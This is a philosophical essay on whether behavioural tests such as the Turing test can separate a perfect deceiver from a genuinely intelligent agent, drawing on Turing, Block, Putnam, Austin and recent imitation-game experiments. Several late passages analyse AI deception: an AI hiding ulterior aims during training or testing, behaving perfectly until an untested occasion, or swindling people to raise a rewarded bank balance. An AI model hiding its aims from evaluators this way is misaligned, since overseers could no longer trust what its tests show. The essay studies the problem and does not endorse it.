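# Whether behavioural tests can tell a perfect deceiver from an intelligent agent

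## What are behavioural tests, and what would a perfect deceiver be?

A behavioural test is a way of judging a system only by its responses to inputs. Oral examinations, chess matches, driving tests and the question sets that companies use to compare chatbots are all behavioural tests. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known example in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with the question of whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether a machine could pass such a test and still lack what the testers were looking for.

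The extreme case is a perfect deceiver, a system that lacks the property in question but answers every test exactly as a system with the property would.

1. To deceive a tester about a property is to produce the behaviour that the test rewards, without having the property.
2. A perfect deceiver produces that behaviour on every test.
3. So a perfect deceiver never fails.
4. A system that really has the property passes too.
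5. So no pass, and no run of passes, separates the perfect deceiver from the genuine case.

Anyone who accepts the premises more or less has to accept the conclusion, but the premises don't establish that a perfect deceiver exists or could exist. A perfect banknote forger is just as easy to define, and a bank can't learn anything about its vaults from that definition. The argument depends mostly on what "deceive" and "perfect" mean, and its conclusion may change depending on which property the system lacks.

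### The imitation game

Turing started with a guessing game for three people. A man and a woman sit in a separate room from an interrogator, who puts written questions to both and has to say which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, while the woman tries to help, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrong as often as before. In the version people usually mean today, the interrogator questions a machine and a person and must pick out the person.

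The philosopher Jack Copeland points out in his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper that the man-and-woman game sets the standard for the machine. The machine does well if it fools interrogators as often as the man does, so the test measured machines against a human deceiver from the start.

Turing expected the machine to deceive the interrogator. An interrogator might identify a computer by its very accurate arithmetic, and Turing replied that the machine would make mistakes on purpose. In one of his sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after a pause of about thirty seconds gets the answer 105621 instead of the correct 105721.

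Turing was blunter in a January 1952 BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, titled *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952). He said the machine "has to pretend to be a man" and would pass only if the pretence was reasonably convincing (quoted in Shieber, 2007, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*). A jury would judge many times and would sometimes be dealing with a real man, so its members could not just say "machine" every time without thinking. In *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* (IEEE Spectrum), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot adds that the judges could ask anything and the machine could use "all sorts of tricks". Turing also said that he did not want to define thinking.

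Every machine that passes Turing's test deceives somebody about being human, but the perfect deceiver in the numbered argument has to fake the thinking as well. A spy who passes for a local baker lies about being a baker but really does speak the language, and a machine could likewise lie about being human while really thinking. An intelligent machine could also fail the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes hypothetical intelligent machines that refuse on moral grounds to lie, so the question "Are you a machine?" would expose them at once. On Copeland's reading, success in the game is arguably enough for thinking, but failure doesn't show whether a machine thinks.

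### Behaviour, disposition and capacity

A woman drives past a speed camera at thirty miles an hour. That is her behaviour, and the camera records it. Her disposition is what she would do in given circumstances, such as on the same road at midnight with the camera gone. Her capacity is what she can do if she has a reason to and nothing gets in the way, which presumably includes driving at thirty and at ninety. The camera's record is good evidence that she can drive at thirty, but poor evidence of how she would drive at midnight with the camera gone.

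Researchers who evaluate AI systems make the same distinctions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a machine-learning system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The paper also separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). A failed test can therefore mean either that the system can't do the task or that it can but for some reason didn't.

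*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a pair of imitation-game experiments that show the difference between what a system can do and what it is disposed to do. Participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and an AI system at the same time, then said which was the person. When the experimenters instructed GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model from early 2025, to adopt a humanlike persona, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without that instruction, the figure was 36%. The model was the same in both conditions, so a few lines of instruction had changed its disposition but not its capability. Anyone who saw only the lower figure would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

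Capacities and dispositions also behave differently under measurement, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put this into mathematics. A standard model from educational testing gives the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the change from failing to passing, and σ an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For what they call propensities, meaning systematic tendencies such as caution or sycophancy, they multiply two such curves facing opposite ways:

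A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, A is a scaling factor, and success is likely only when θ is between b₁ and b₂. In their example, a system chooses between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system chooses the 1% chance of $500 and an over-cautious one chooses the certain $10, though both may be able to calculate the expected values. Tendencies they estimated from one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks held back from the estimate, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either alone.

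To fake an ability, a system only has to score above a threshold, but to fake a tendency, it has to keep its responses within a range that differs from item to item.

### Deception with and without intention

To deceive, on the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. "Deceive" is a success verb, like "win", so deception occurs only if someone ends up with a false belief. The definition also excludes accidents. If Steffi mentions a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis, many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him.

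Under this definition, a perfect deceiver would need beliefs and intentions, and so would already have some of the features of a mind. Someone could therefore win the argument that a perfect deceiver of intelligence is impossible merely through the choice of definition. The definition is also hard to apply to AI systems, because people disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. Thormann (2026) observes in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that researchers often define AI deception by observable behaviour for this reason.

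The online essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* defines deception without reference to intention, building on a branch of game theory about signals. A sender observes some state of the world and emits a signal, and a receiver sees the signal and revises its probabilities. The signal is deceptive if it lowers the probability the receiver gives to the truth and benefits the sender. "Benefit" here means only that the behaviour is rewarded and so happens more often, which doesn't require anyone to want anything. Requiring a benefit distinguishes signals that mislead systematically from those that mislead by chance.

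Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* copy the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males they attract. In the essay's worked example, which uses invented species and numbers, a male exploring a patch of forest starts with probability 1/3 that it holds a mate, 1/6 that it holds a predator and 1/2 that it holds nothing. If only mates have ever flashed, a flash makes him certain that the patch holds a mate. When a predator flashes for the first time, his probability for "predator" therefore falls from 1/6 to 0, even though a predator is there. The flash is deceptive because he has updated in the wrong direction and the predator gets a meal.

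Over generations, the prey then adapt and come to treat a flash as meaning a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. Seeing the flash now raises the probability of a predator, so under the definition the predator no longer deceives the prey, even though it still eats some of them. A reader of the essay gave a stronger example of the same weakness, using a treasure hunt. The object is equally likely to be north, south, east or west, and two-thirds of witnesses are honest while the rest point in the opposite direction. If the object is in the north and a hostile witness says "south", the searcher's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but the probability for south rises to 2/3, so the searcher goes south. The witness has plainly deceived the searcher, but this doesn't count as deception under the definition because the probability of the true location went up.

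Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, propose a fix. They call a trait deceptive if its function is to cause a false representation in the receiver by partially copying a model that would cause the same representation. The function may come from natural selection or from a human intention, so the definition covers both fireflies and liars. It also handles the treasure hunt, since "it's in the south" is false. But applying the definition requires saying what a receiver represents, which is not easy for simple creatures.

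For behavioural tests, the broad notion of deception is the useful one. Suppose engineers keep only the version of a program that scores best. The program is then a sender rewarded for passing, and the tester is the receiver. If a simple trick raises scores, it will spread through later versions, and the program need not intend to deceive any more than a firefly does. Thormann fairly objects that behavioural definitions of this general kind do not consistently distinguish deception from mere error. This objection matters most if the worry is that a system has plans, and much less if the worry is that it might pass without being intelligent.

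On the signalling account, deception also depends on honest communication. The predator's flash works only because mates flash too. Similarly, someone who passes a test without knowing the subject can fool the examiner only because people who pass usually do know it.

### How perfect is perfect?

A deceiver could be perfect in at least three strengths.

A deceiver might be *perfect so far*, meaning that it has matched an intelligent agent on every test it has been given. In this sense, "it never fails" means only that it hasn't failed yet, and it may fail the next test.

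A deceiver might be *perfect under test*, matching the genuine case on every test anyone could give. This definition needs a stated range of tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the imitation game's length, number of exchanges and pass mark are all adjustable, and that the familiar figures of five minutes and 70% come from a prediction Turing made, not from the test itself. An imaginary machine with a stored reply for every possible hour-long conversation would be perfect under tests of up to an hour, but it might fail a longer one.

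Or it might be *perfect throughout*, matching the genuine case in everything it ever does, whether or not anyone is testing.

By definition, a deceiver that is perfect under test or perfect throughout never fails within the relevant range. Step 3 of the argument is therefore certain but uninformative, like "no bachelor is married". Testing also can't establish that a system fits either description, because a finite series of passes shows only that it has been perfect so far.

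Real systems can deceive well, but not perfectly. GPT-4.5 with its persona failed to convince in 27% of conversations, and its 73% success rate also counts against it. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that by the logic of the game a machine should never beat people at being human, and that the best possible score is 50%, because two people from the same pool would each get picked half the time on average. Over a hundred conversations, the count for such a player would typically stray from fifty by about five, so someone who only kept a tally would notice a player on seventy-three. An unusually convincing person might score that high, so the tally separates GPT-4.5 from the average participant but not from every participant. By this standard, Meta's LLaMa-3.1 was the better copy, with a score of 56% according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real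 Humans*.

The same numbers show that the argument is worded slightly wrong, because genuinely intelligent agents fail too. Whenever a participant picked GPT-4.5 as the human, a real human failed the Turing test. Strictly, then, a perfect deceiver would fail exactly as often as an intelligent agent does, and in the same kinds of situation. The conclusion still holds, because it requires only that the two perform alike.

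Two systems can also match in the probabilities of their answers, even if their individual answers differ. Turing gave the example of a differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact results. A digital computer could not predict exactly what the analyser would answer if asked for π, but it could choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. Two systems are observationally equivalent under a stated set of tests if they give the same outputs, or the same probabilities of outputs, under those tests.

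Matching on this scale is possible, at least in theory. Turing also argued that a digital computer with enough storage and speed could mimic any machine that moves between distinct states, and that an interrogator couldn't tell the two apart. But a perfect deceiver must also lack the property being tested for, and mimicry doesn't ensure that, since a computer that perfectly mimics an adding machine can add.

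A deceiver must also differ from the real thing in some way. Artiga and Paternotte remark that an identical copy of a bee, right down to its DNA, would be another bee rather than a mimic. A perfect deceiver behaves exactly like the real thing, so the difference must lie in its internal workings or its history. Whether such a difference could mean that it lacks the property depends on the property.

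### An ability, a mental state or an aim

Shieber compares two examples. Peter stays in bed coughing, and his friend Victoria says he isn't really sick but is faking it to get out of school, which makes sense. Pietro has been chatting for an hour in perfect Italian, and Victoria says he isn't really fluent but is faking it to win a scholarship for Italian speakers, which is silly. Sickness has a hidden cause, a germ, and coughing is only a symptom of it. Fluency has no hidden cause that could be missing while someone speaks perfect Italian.

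Fluency is the ability to produce the kind of behaviour that the test samples. Someone who lacks it can fake it for a few minutes with a phrasebook and some luck with the questions. Turing mentions the oral examination, or viva voce, as the usual way to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". But the longer a faker keeps it up under free questioning, the less clear it becomes what he is supposed to lack. A deceiver who lacks the ability but passes every possible test begins to sound like a contradiction.

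Mental states look more like Peter's cold. Jefferson, whom Turing quotes, said in 1949 that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, as opposed to "merely artificially signal" it. On that view, a machine could show every outward sign of joy or grief forever without feeling either, so a perfect deceiver would at least be conceivable. Turing replied that anyone who follows this view to its conclusion must also doubt that other people have minds, and that we have a "polite convention" of not doing so. His reply gives a reason to treat machines and people alike, but it doesn't show that the outward signs of a feeling are the same as the feeling itself.

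Defenders and opponents of the test disagree about what kind of thing intelligence is. Shieber describes the defenders as thinking of it like fluent Italian, which no one can fake without actually speaking it, and the opponents as thinking of it like a bad cold, whose symptoms a healthy person can fake. Opponents therefore find it obvious that intelligence could be faked, while defenders find the idea ridiculous.

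An aim raises a different doubt, about what the system would do given the chance. The system is already behaving well, so nobody doubts that it can. The online essay *Deceptive AI ≠ Deceptively-aligned AI* distinguishes ordinary deception from a special case in which an AI produces highly rewarded outputs during training in order to hide ulterior motives. Its example of ordinary deception begins with an AI rewarded whenever the balance of a real bank account goes up. If that AI started swindling people, it would be deceiving them to pursue the aim its trainers had rewarded.

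Whether a system is faking an aim depends on what it would do in other circumstances, as with the driver at midnight. A system that fakes its aim can therefore behave perfectly under test without much difficulty, provided that the tests differ from the occasions it is waiting for. Thormann concludes that skilled deception may be behaviourally indistinguishable from honesty, and looks for a definition that gives researchers something internal to search for. Even the idea of a deceiver that never misbehaves is coherent, because the system would have misbehaved if the right occasion had come. For example, a clerk may intend to rob the till as soon as the manager leaves the room, but keep a clean record because the manager never leaves.

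## Does faking intelligence perfectly require intelligence?

In philosophy, the standard perfect pretenders are people who hide pain. Hilary Putnam invented them in *Brains and Behavior* (1965) to attack logical behaviourism, the view that statements about minds translate into statements about actual and possible behaviour. If logical behaviourism were true, nobody could be a perfect deceiver about anything mental, because someone who behaved in every possible way like a person in pain would be in pain.

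### People who never show their pain

Putnam compared pain with polio. After the discovery of the polio virus, doctors said that some patients with all the symptoms but no virus had not had polio. Putnam argued that the doctors had not changed the meaning of "polio", which had always meant the disease that normally causes those symptoms, whatever it turned out to be. Similarly, he thought that "pain" refers to the usual cause of wincing and groaning rather than to the behaviour itself. A cause can occur without its usual effects, and something else can produce the same effects. Shieber's example of the schoolboy with a cold has the same structure.

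Putnam then imagined a community of "super-spartans", who feel and dislike pain as much as anyone but suppress every involuntary sign of it. They occasionally admit to being in pain, but they do so calmly. A behaviourist could answer that their children still scream, so Putnam supposed that after millions of years the children are born already speaking the language and disapproving of displays of pain. Finally, he imagined "super-super-spartans", who never admit to pain and pretend not to know the word. One of them may be thinking that he will scream if this goes on for another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family, but he says nothing. Putnam concluded that "X has a pain" by itself implies nothing about behaviour, because what people do about a pain depends on what else they believe and want.

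According to *Spartans, strawmen, and symptoms*, most behaviourists claimed only that being in pain makes some discoverable difference to how a person is disposed to behave, not that everyone in pain moans. This weaker claim holds up fairly well against the super-super-spartans, who would presumably scream if they stopped caring about the family's reputation. But it doesn't help a tester much, because the tester would have to make them stop caring, and that may not work on people who have hidden their pain for millions of years.

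The reverse case is a person who feels nothing but acts out agony perfectly. Putnam comes close to this case late in his paper, where he supposes that scientists learn to decode brain waves into unspoken thoughts. The super-super-spartans' waves decode into complaints about pain, but the scientists then find a second kind of wave, which decodes into gloating that the Earthlings have been fooled and there was never any pain. Putnam's spartans show that someone can have pain without any disposition to pain behaviour. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), treats perfect pain-pretenders as their exact counterpart, because they show that someone can have the disposition without the pain.

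### Why the reverse case fails for intelligence

Block noticed that only half of this carries over to intelligence. An intelligent machine could easily act stupid, for example because its program made it believe that acting intelligently was against its interests. But he argued that any system that could perfectly pretend to be intelligent would seem to have to be intelligent.

He explained the difference by looking at what might produce the behaviour. Pain behaviour can come from pain together with ordinary preferences, or from an overwhelming desire to appear to be in pain, without any pain. The parallel for intelligence would be an overwhelming desire to appear intelligent, without any intelligence, but that combination doesn't seem to produce intelligent behaviour.

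An actor can learn to limp by watching people limp, without his own leg hurting. Finding a mistake in a proof is harder to fake. If an examiner gives a pretender a new ten-line proof and asks which line contains the mistake, the pretender has to name the line that someone who followed the proof would name. Unless he is lucky or has help, he can find it only by following the proof himself, and the examiner can always test him again with another proof.

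By "intelligence" Block meant the possession of thought or reason, not the quality that one person has more of than another. He mentions a man of very low ability with a photographic memory, who recites brilliant philosophical conversation that a team of philosophers has written for him. If the man wants to appear clever and thinks that reciting will do it, he is intelligent in Block's sense, even though he is faking how clever he is. So neither he nor anyone else who pretends on purpose is a counterexample to the claim that pretending takes at least some intelligence.

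Block did not think this saved behaviourism. He made the point to be fair to his opponents, then argued against them with an imagined machine that has no mental states and gives replies that people stored in it beforehand. The observation therefore applies to pretenders who work out their answers as they go, but not to a system whose answers somebody else worked out earlier. Whether such a system could pass every test is a separate question.

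Shieber illustrates the contrast with more everyday examples. Peter could fake a cold, but Pietro could not fake fluency in Italian. Shieber also imagines that Peter gets straight A's and two perfect scores on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and Victoria says he is just faking intelligence to get into a good school. That sounds ridiculous, though it would sound less so if Peter had bought the answers. In his other case, a room takes in slips of paper written in Italian and returns fluent, amusing and insightful replies. After an hour, Victoria says the room is just faking intelligence. Shieber thinks anyone who finds this silly too can see why critics of the Turing test have a hard case to make.

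But the room is a harder case than Pietro. Pietro is a person, so everybody assumes he understands what he says, and the example gives no reason to separate understanding Italian from being able to converse in it. The room can plainly hold a conversation in Italian, but whether anything in it understands Italian is a further question, which looks more like a question about germs. Shieber lists what various critics have taken the germ to be: for John Searle it is intentionality (roughly, thoughts being about something), for Keith Gunderson flexibility of behaviour, and for Block "richness of information processing". So the Italian example shows that a sustained and free performance of an ability requires having it, but not that intelligence is nothing more than an ability.

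*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026) bases its definition on the idea that faking intelligence requires having it. An agent B talks to a partner that is equally likely to be another copy of B or a different agent, A, pretending to be B. B then guesses which it was. A counts as at least as intelligent as B if B guesses right with probability at most 1/2 + ε, where ε is a small allowance. The paper reasons that if A can produce whatever B produces, then A can do everything B can do, at least as far as B can tell.

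The last qualification is a serious problem, because if B can only guess at random, every other agent counts as at least as intelligent as B, even a program that types random letters. Mitropolsky also writes that any two agents are comparable, which seems to be wrong. If a Finn and an Italian don't speak each other's language, the Finn can't pass for an Italian among Italians, nor the Italian for a Finn among Finns. The definition measures the ability to pass for a particular agent, so under it neither is at least as intelligent as the other.

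### Pretending by doing the real thing

Sometimes the best way to pretend to do something is to do it. Errol Bedford had argued that a man who pretends to be angry and goes on to smash the furniture is no longer pretending. The philosopher J. L. Austin replied in *Pretending* (1957–8) that if the deception mattered enough, the man might bite the carpet to make it convincing. Being angry is more than behaving in some way in public, so no amount of behaviour turns the pretence into anger.

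Physical deeds are different, as three of Austin's examples show. A magician pretending to saw a girl in half has to stop short of doing so, because once the saw cuts into her he is no longer pretending. Two wrongdoers who are caught in the act and decide to pretend to be sawing a tree are better off really sawing it. A window-cleaner cleans the windows very well while noting the valuables inside. Austin allows that this man really is cleaning the windows the whole time, but he is still pretending, because he cleans them to disguise what he is up to. For Austin, pretending essentially means using public behaviour to disguise some reality. The magician disguises the fact that he isn't sawing the girl, and the window-cleaner disguises his plan to steal.

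English roughly distinguishes pretending to do something from pretending to be doing it. "He's only pretending to clean the windows" suggests that the windows will stay dirty, while "He's only pretending to be cleaning the windows" allows that they may end up clean. Austin applies the same distinction to chess. Someone who makes three random moves and resigns is pretending to play, while someone who plays properly for some hidden purpose is pretending to be playing. By this standard, a program that beats strong players can't be pretending to find good moves, even if it is pretending in some other way.

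A few words for actions do imply a purpose. Austin notes that genuinely playing chess may require trying to win, or at least not to lose. He also asks, without answering, whether a man who pretends to play golf could keep it up for the whole course and still not be playing golf. If the man gets round in par, there may be some doubt about whether he was "really playing", but he can clearly hit a golf ball.

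The examples of pain, proofs and windows suggest that a system can hide an ability but can't reliably show one unless something in the system has it. This follows almost directly from the definition of a capacity. A system that lacks the motive may never show what it can do, and Block adds that a paralysed person has the capacity to respond sensibly but not the means to use it. But a system that repeatedly succeeds at tasks it couldn't have prepared for is able to do them, since it has done them. The word "reliably" excludes luck, because a random typist could in principle produce a sensible reply or two. The words "something in the system" allow for the case of a chess player called Jones.

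### The player who copies

In Block's example, Jones plays brilliantly against two of the world's foremost grandmasters at once, with Black against the first and White against the second. He waits for the first grandmaster's opening move and plays it against the second. He then plays the second grandmaster's reply against the first, and so on. The grandmasters are really playing each other through Jones. He got the idea from a comic book. Another philosopher, Georges Rey, told Block that the story is true.

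Jones always scores exactly one point out of two, because he either wins one game and loses the other or draws both. That is a grandmaster's score against two of the best players in the world. An observer watching only one board would see nothing suspicious, because every move on it would be a grandmaster's move.

Jones reliably shows brilliant chess without being able to play it, which seems to challenge the asymmetry. But the ability is in the room. It belongs to the grandmasters, and the observer is mistaken about who has it. The trick also depends on conditions that an organiser can change. If Jones has White in both games, he has no first move to copy. If the two games start from different positions, the moves from one soon make no sense in the other. If one grandmaster leaves, Jones has to choose his own moves against the other.

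Block argues that a performance is misleading to the degree that it "merely echoes the intelligence of another system". He compares it to a two-way radio, which gives sensible replies to whatever one says into it, although nobody would credit the radio with the capacity to make them. As long as a clever person is at the other end, no question could reveal that the radio is only relaying the replies. Someone would have to cut the connection or follow the signal to find out. A tester who relies only on the conversation can therefore correctly conclude that an intelligent being is answering but be mistaken about where it is.

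In a footnote, Block adds that an echo machine is unintelligent because its information processing is of the most elementary kind, not because it copies. It would be just as stupid if it had come into being by cosmic accident and nobody had thought up its replies. Jones, by contrast, has to tell the boards apart and remember whose move it is, so he has some abilities of his own, though not the one the spectators came to see.

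### Tests that reward seeming human

Reliable success on a test shows an ability, but not necessarily the one the tester meant to measure. Pantsar (2025) raises this objection to the Turing test in *Intelligence is not deception*. A machine passes by impersonating a person, and he doesn't see why intelligence should have much to do with impersonation. Many birds lure predators away by acting injured, and biologists usually take this to be instinct, so a machine might deceive without being intelligent. The test could also fail an intelligent machine that is bad at passing for human.

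Pantsar's main example is Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that deceived 33% of its interrogators in 2014. It presented itself as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine with a pet guinea pig. This character helped hide the program's failings, because interrogators could attribute strange answers to his age or his English. Pantsar observes that the AI community was mostly unimpressed, and that hardly anyone concluded that the chatbot was intelligent.

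Newer and much better systems haven't removed the problem. In experiments by Jones and Bergen, participants asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned linguistic style (27%) and how the conversation flowed (23%). Verdicts that cited a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. A witness who didn't know something that any AI should know was probably a person, so a machine has to hide some of what it knows to do well.

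The experiment also included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s that looks for keywords and answers with stock phrases. Participants took ELIZA for the human in 23% of its games, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model playing without a humanlike persona, in 21%. Unlike ELIZA, GPT-4o can write working programs and explain calculus, so these scores can't be measuring general ability. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that in an earlier Jones and Bergen experiment, where interrogators spoke to one partner at a time, even humans passed as human in only 66% of games.

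Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, defend the test, but as a measure of whether a model can present itself credibly as a member of a particular social world. They ran it in Finnish with ChatGPT 5.2, expecting the model to do worse than in English, but it passed. Of 36 final judgements, 17 were correct, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. They argue that calling this "surface mimicry" underrates how much competence it takes. Some evidence supports this. In earlier research of the same kind, second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns. A language model that knew the slang and facts of rock climbing couldn't talk convincingly to climbers about fear.

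Even so, Segersven and Henttonen's figures suggest that the model passed partly because many judges believed that machines don't write colloquially. Judges could ask several questions, and after each pair of answers they said which respondent was human. Segersven and Henttonen scored these judgements by subtracting the wrong ones from the correct ones and dividing by the total, so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across all 178 judgements, the score was −0.02. Where judges relied on language, often by treating colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, it was −0.35, which is much worse than guessing. For the remaining 120 judgements, it works out at about +0.14. The model's command of colloquial Finnish is still a real ability that it couldn't have faked.

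Stricter judges would cause the opposite problem. In *Peeking behind the screen*, Robert French argues that only something that had lived a human life in a human body could pass a rigorous Turing test. He compares it to testing people's strength by asking them to lift a 25-tonne rock. Anyone who lifted it would certainly be strong, but nobody could, so the test can't identify strong people.

Pantsar proposes putting an AI system into a working community, such as a group of mathematicians, without telling the members. After enough interactions, the researchers ask them whether they recognised it as a computer. The system's developers should have been trying to build a good mathematician rather than a good impostor. The test would at least make the system do some mathematics. But the system still passes only if nobody recognises it as a computer, so one that proved excellent theorems in an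 obviously machinelike style would fail.

### Harnad's reply

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad answered the charge of trickery in *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992). He argues that the party game was only a metaphor, and that the real test is whether a machine could be a pen-pal to anyone, for a lifetime, with letters nobody could tell from a person's. We would conclude that a human pen-pal had a mind without ever meeting him, so Harnad thinks it would be arbitrary to demand more of a machine. He calls talk of percentages "just numerology". He compares designing such a machine with designing a plane, which has to fly. Something that can only fall, jump or taxi isn't a plane, even if a few spectators are convinced that it is.

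A longer and broader test gives a fraud more time to slip up and leaves it fewer ways to pass. In *Minds, Machines and Turing* (2001), Harnad argues that there are always more ways to produce a fragment of what a person can do than to produce all of it. A program can play chess using methods that are useless for anything else. Each further ability the same system has to show rules out some of the methods that were enough for the earlier ones. Eugene Goostman's character worked for a few minutes of chat, but over a lifetime of letters the program would have had to show the boy growing up and improving his English.

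This deals well with Goostman and with short contests in general, but less well with Pantsar's other worry, that an intelligent machine might fail. Harnad's standard is still performance that nobody can tell from a human's, so a brilliant machine that can't imitate a human doesn't meet it. Harnad describes the ability that engineers should aim for, but nobody can wait a lifetime for a test result, so anyone who wants to know whether a particular system has that ability still has to rely on a sample of its behaviour.

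### Abilities, mental states and aims

If intelligence is an ability, faking it perfectly requires it. A system that solves whatever new problems people bring, on its own and for as long as they like, can solve problems. Saying that it was only pretending could only mean that it had some other purpose in solving them. A tester can still doubt whether a limited test sampled enough of the ability or whether the system had outside help.

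The same conclusion doesn't hold for mental states. Harnad says that no empirical test can establish that a system has a mind, because the only way to be sure is to be that system. He also allows that a system that only runs a program might pass by a trick. In Searle's thought experiment, Searle carries out by hand a program that conducts a perfect written correspondence in Chinese, without understanding a word of it. Harnad accepts this as strong evidence against understanding in such systems, although he grants that following the instructions might, in theory, create a second mind that does understand. For systems that can also see and act in the world, he thinks indistinguishable behaviour is the best evidence of a mind that anyone will get.

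Harnad supports this by imagining that nine friends of forty years turn out to be man-made. Three have internal workings quite unlike a human's, three work like humans inside but are made of synthetic materials, and three match humans down to the molecules. He asks which of them we could now safely deprive of their civil rights, and expects the answer "none". That is surely right as a matter of caution. But deciding not to risk wronging a friend doesn't show that he feels anything, and the perfect pain-pretender remains possible in theory.

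A deceiver who hides his aims can have every ability the test asks for. A window-cleaner who plans to come back and steal the silver can clean as well as an honest one. If anything, hiding his aim takes additional ability, since he has to know what an honest man would do and keep doing it while he watches for something else. An AI system that hid its aims during tests would likewise need to be able to do what the testers wanted. The householder can find out how well the man cleans by inspecting the glass, but can't find out that way whether he plans to steal.

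## Could a machine pass every test from stored answers alone?

A pretender who works out his answers as he goes needs intelligence. A machine might avoid this by storing all its answers beforehand, and Block described such a machine in his 1981 paper. He first made the behaviourist view of intelligence as strong as he could. Human judges can be prejudiced against machines or too easily fooled by them, so he left the judges out. He defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, and he let the behaviourists assume that "sensible" could be defined without begging the question. His machine has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

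### How the machine works

If the test lasts an hour, only so much can be typed, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a very large and clever team listing all the conversations in which the machine's side makes sense. The team can be generous about what makes sense. If the judge says "Let's see you talk nonsense", nonsense is a sensible reply. The team will probably need to imagine a specific person answering, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has brought her to a keyboard to answer silly questions.

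The machine stores the list and uses it as follows.

1. The judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the conversations that start with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds all the conversations that start with A, B and C in that order, picks one and types its fourth sentence.

The machine carries on like this until the hour is up. It does nothing with the judge's sentences except compare them with the ones on the list.

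Block also gives a version in which the programmers arrange the conversations as a tree. They write one reply to each possible opening remark. Each reply then branches into everything the judge could say next, again with one reply to each, and so on to the end of the hour. The machine follows the branches that match the judge's remarks. Since it no longer chooses at random, a judge who types the same remarks will always get the same replies. Judges who compared notes might therefore catch it, as the computer scientist Drew McDermott points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). The machine also needs a time limit fixed in advance.

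McDermott traces one path through such a tree. The judge types "It's so sunny today", and the machine goes to the branch for that remark and types the reply stored there, that the forecast was for rain. The judge types "Yes, I lied", which leads to a branch further down with the reply "I guess I pass the first part of the test!" If the judge then asked what the lie was, the machine would follow the branch for that question and type that the judge had called the day sunny. It would seem to remember the start of the conversation, but it would have kept only its place in the tree.

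The programmers have to write every reply in advance. If a judge says his name is Pradeep and later asks the machine to repeat it, an ordinary program would store the name and retrieve it. The tree instead needs a separate branch for every possible name, each with the right answer already written further down. McDermott notes that the replies also need stored delays, because Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. The machine also can't discuss recent news, since the programmers finish their work before the test. Block would let them imitate an intelligent Robinson Crusoe who has heard nothing for twenty-five years.

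Other people had the basic idea before Block. In 1956 the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy sketched a machine that uses a "dictionary" to look up its response to every possible input, given what has gone before. They thought it would satisfy Turing's definition of thinking but not the ordinary meaning of the word. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a gramophone the size of a planet, with a recorded answer to every question. He remarked that the gramophone's designer would have to record whole sequences of conversation, not just single answers (quoted in Paweł Łupkowski, *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim*, 2024).

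### Psychologism

Block says that his machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, someone on the team thought of that pun as a reply to that conversation and deserves the credit. Block uses this to argue for psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Two systems could match in everything they do, and in everything they would do if people said other things to them, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not intelligent at all.

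Block is careful to avoid prejudice against unfamiliar minds. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. This is consistent with psychologism, which requires only that at least one way of producing behaviour, the one his machine uses, doesn't count as intelligent. Most philosophers seem to agree with him that the machine would not be intelligent, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports a consensus on this.

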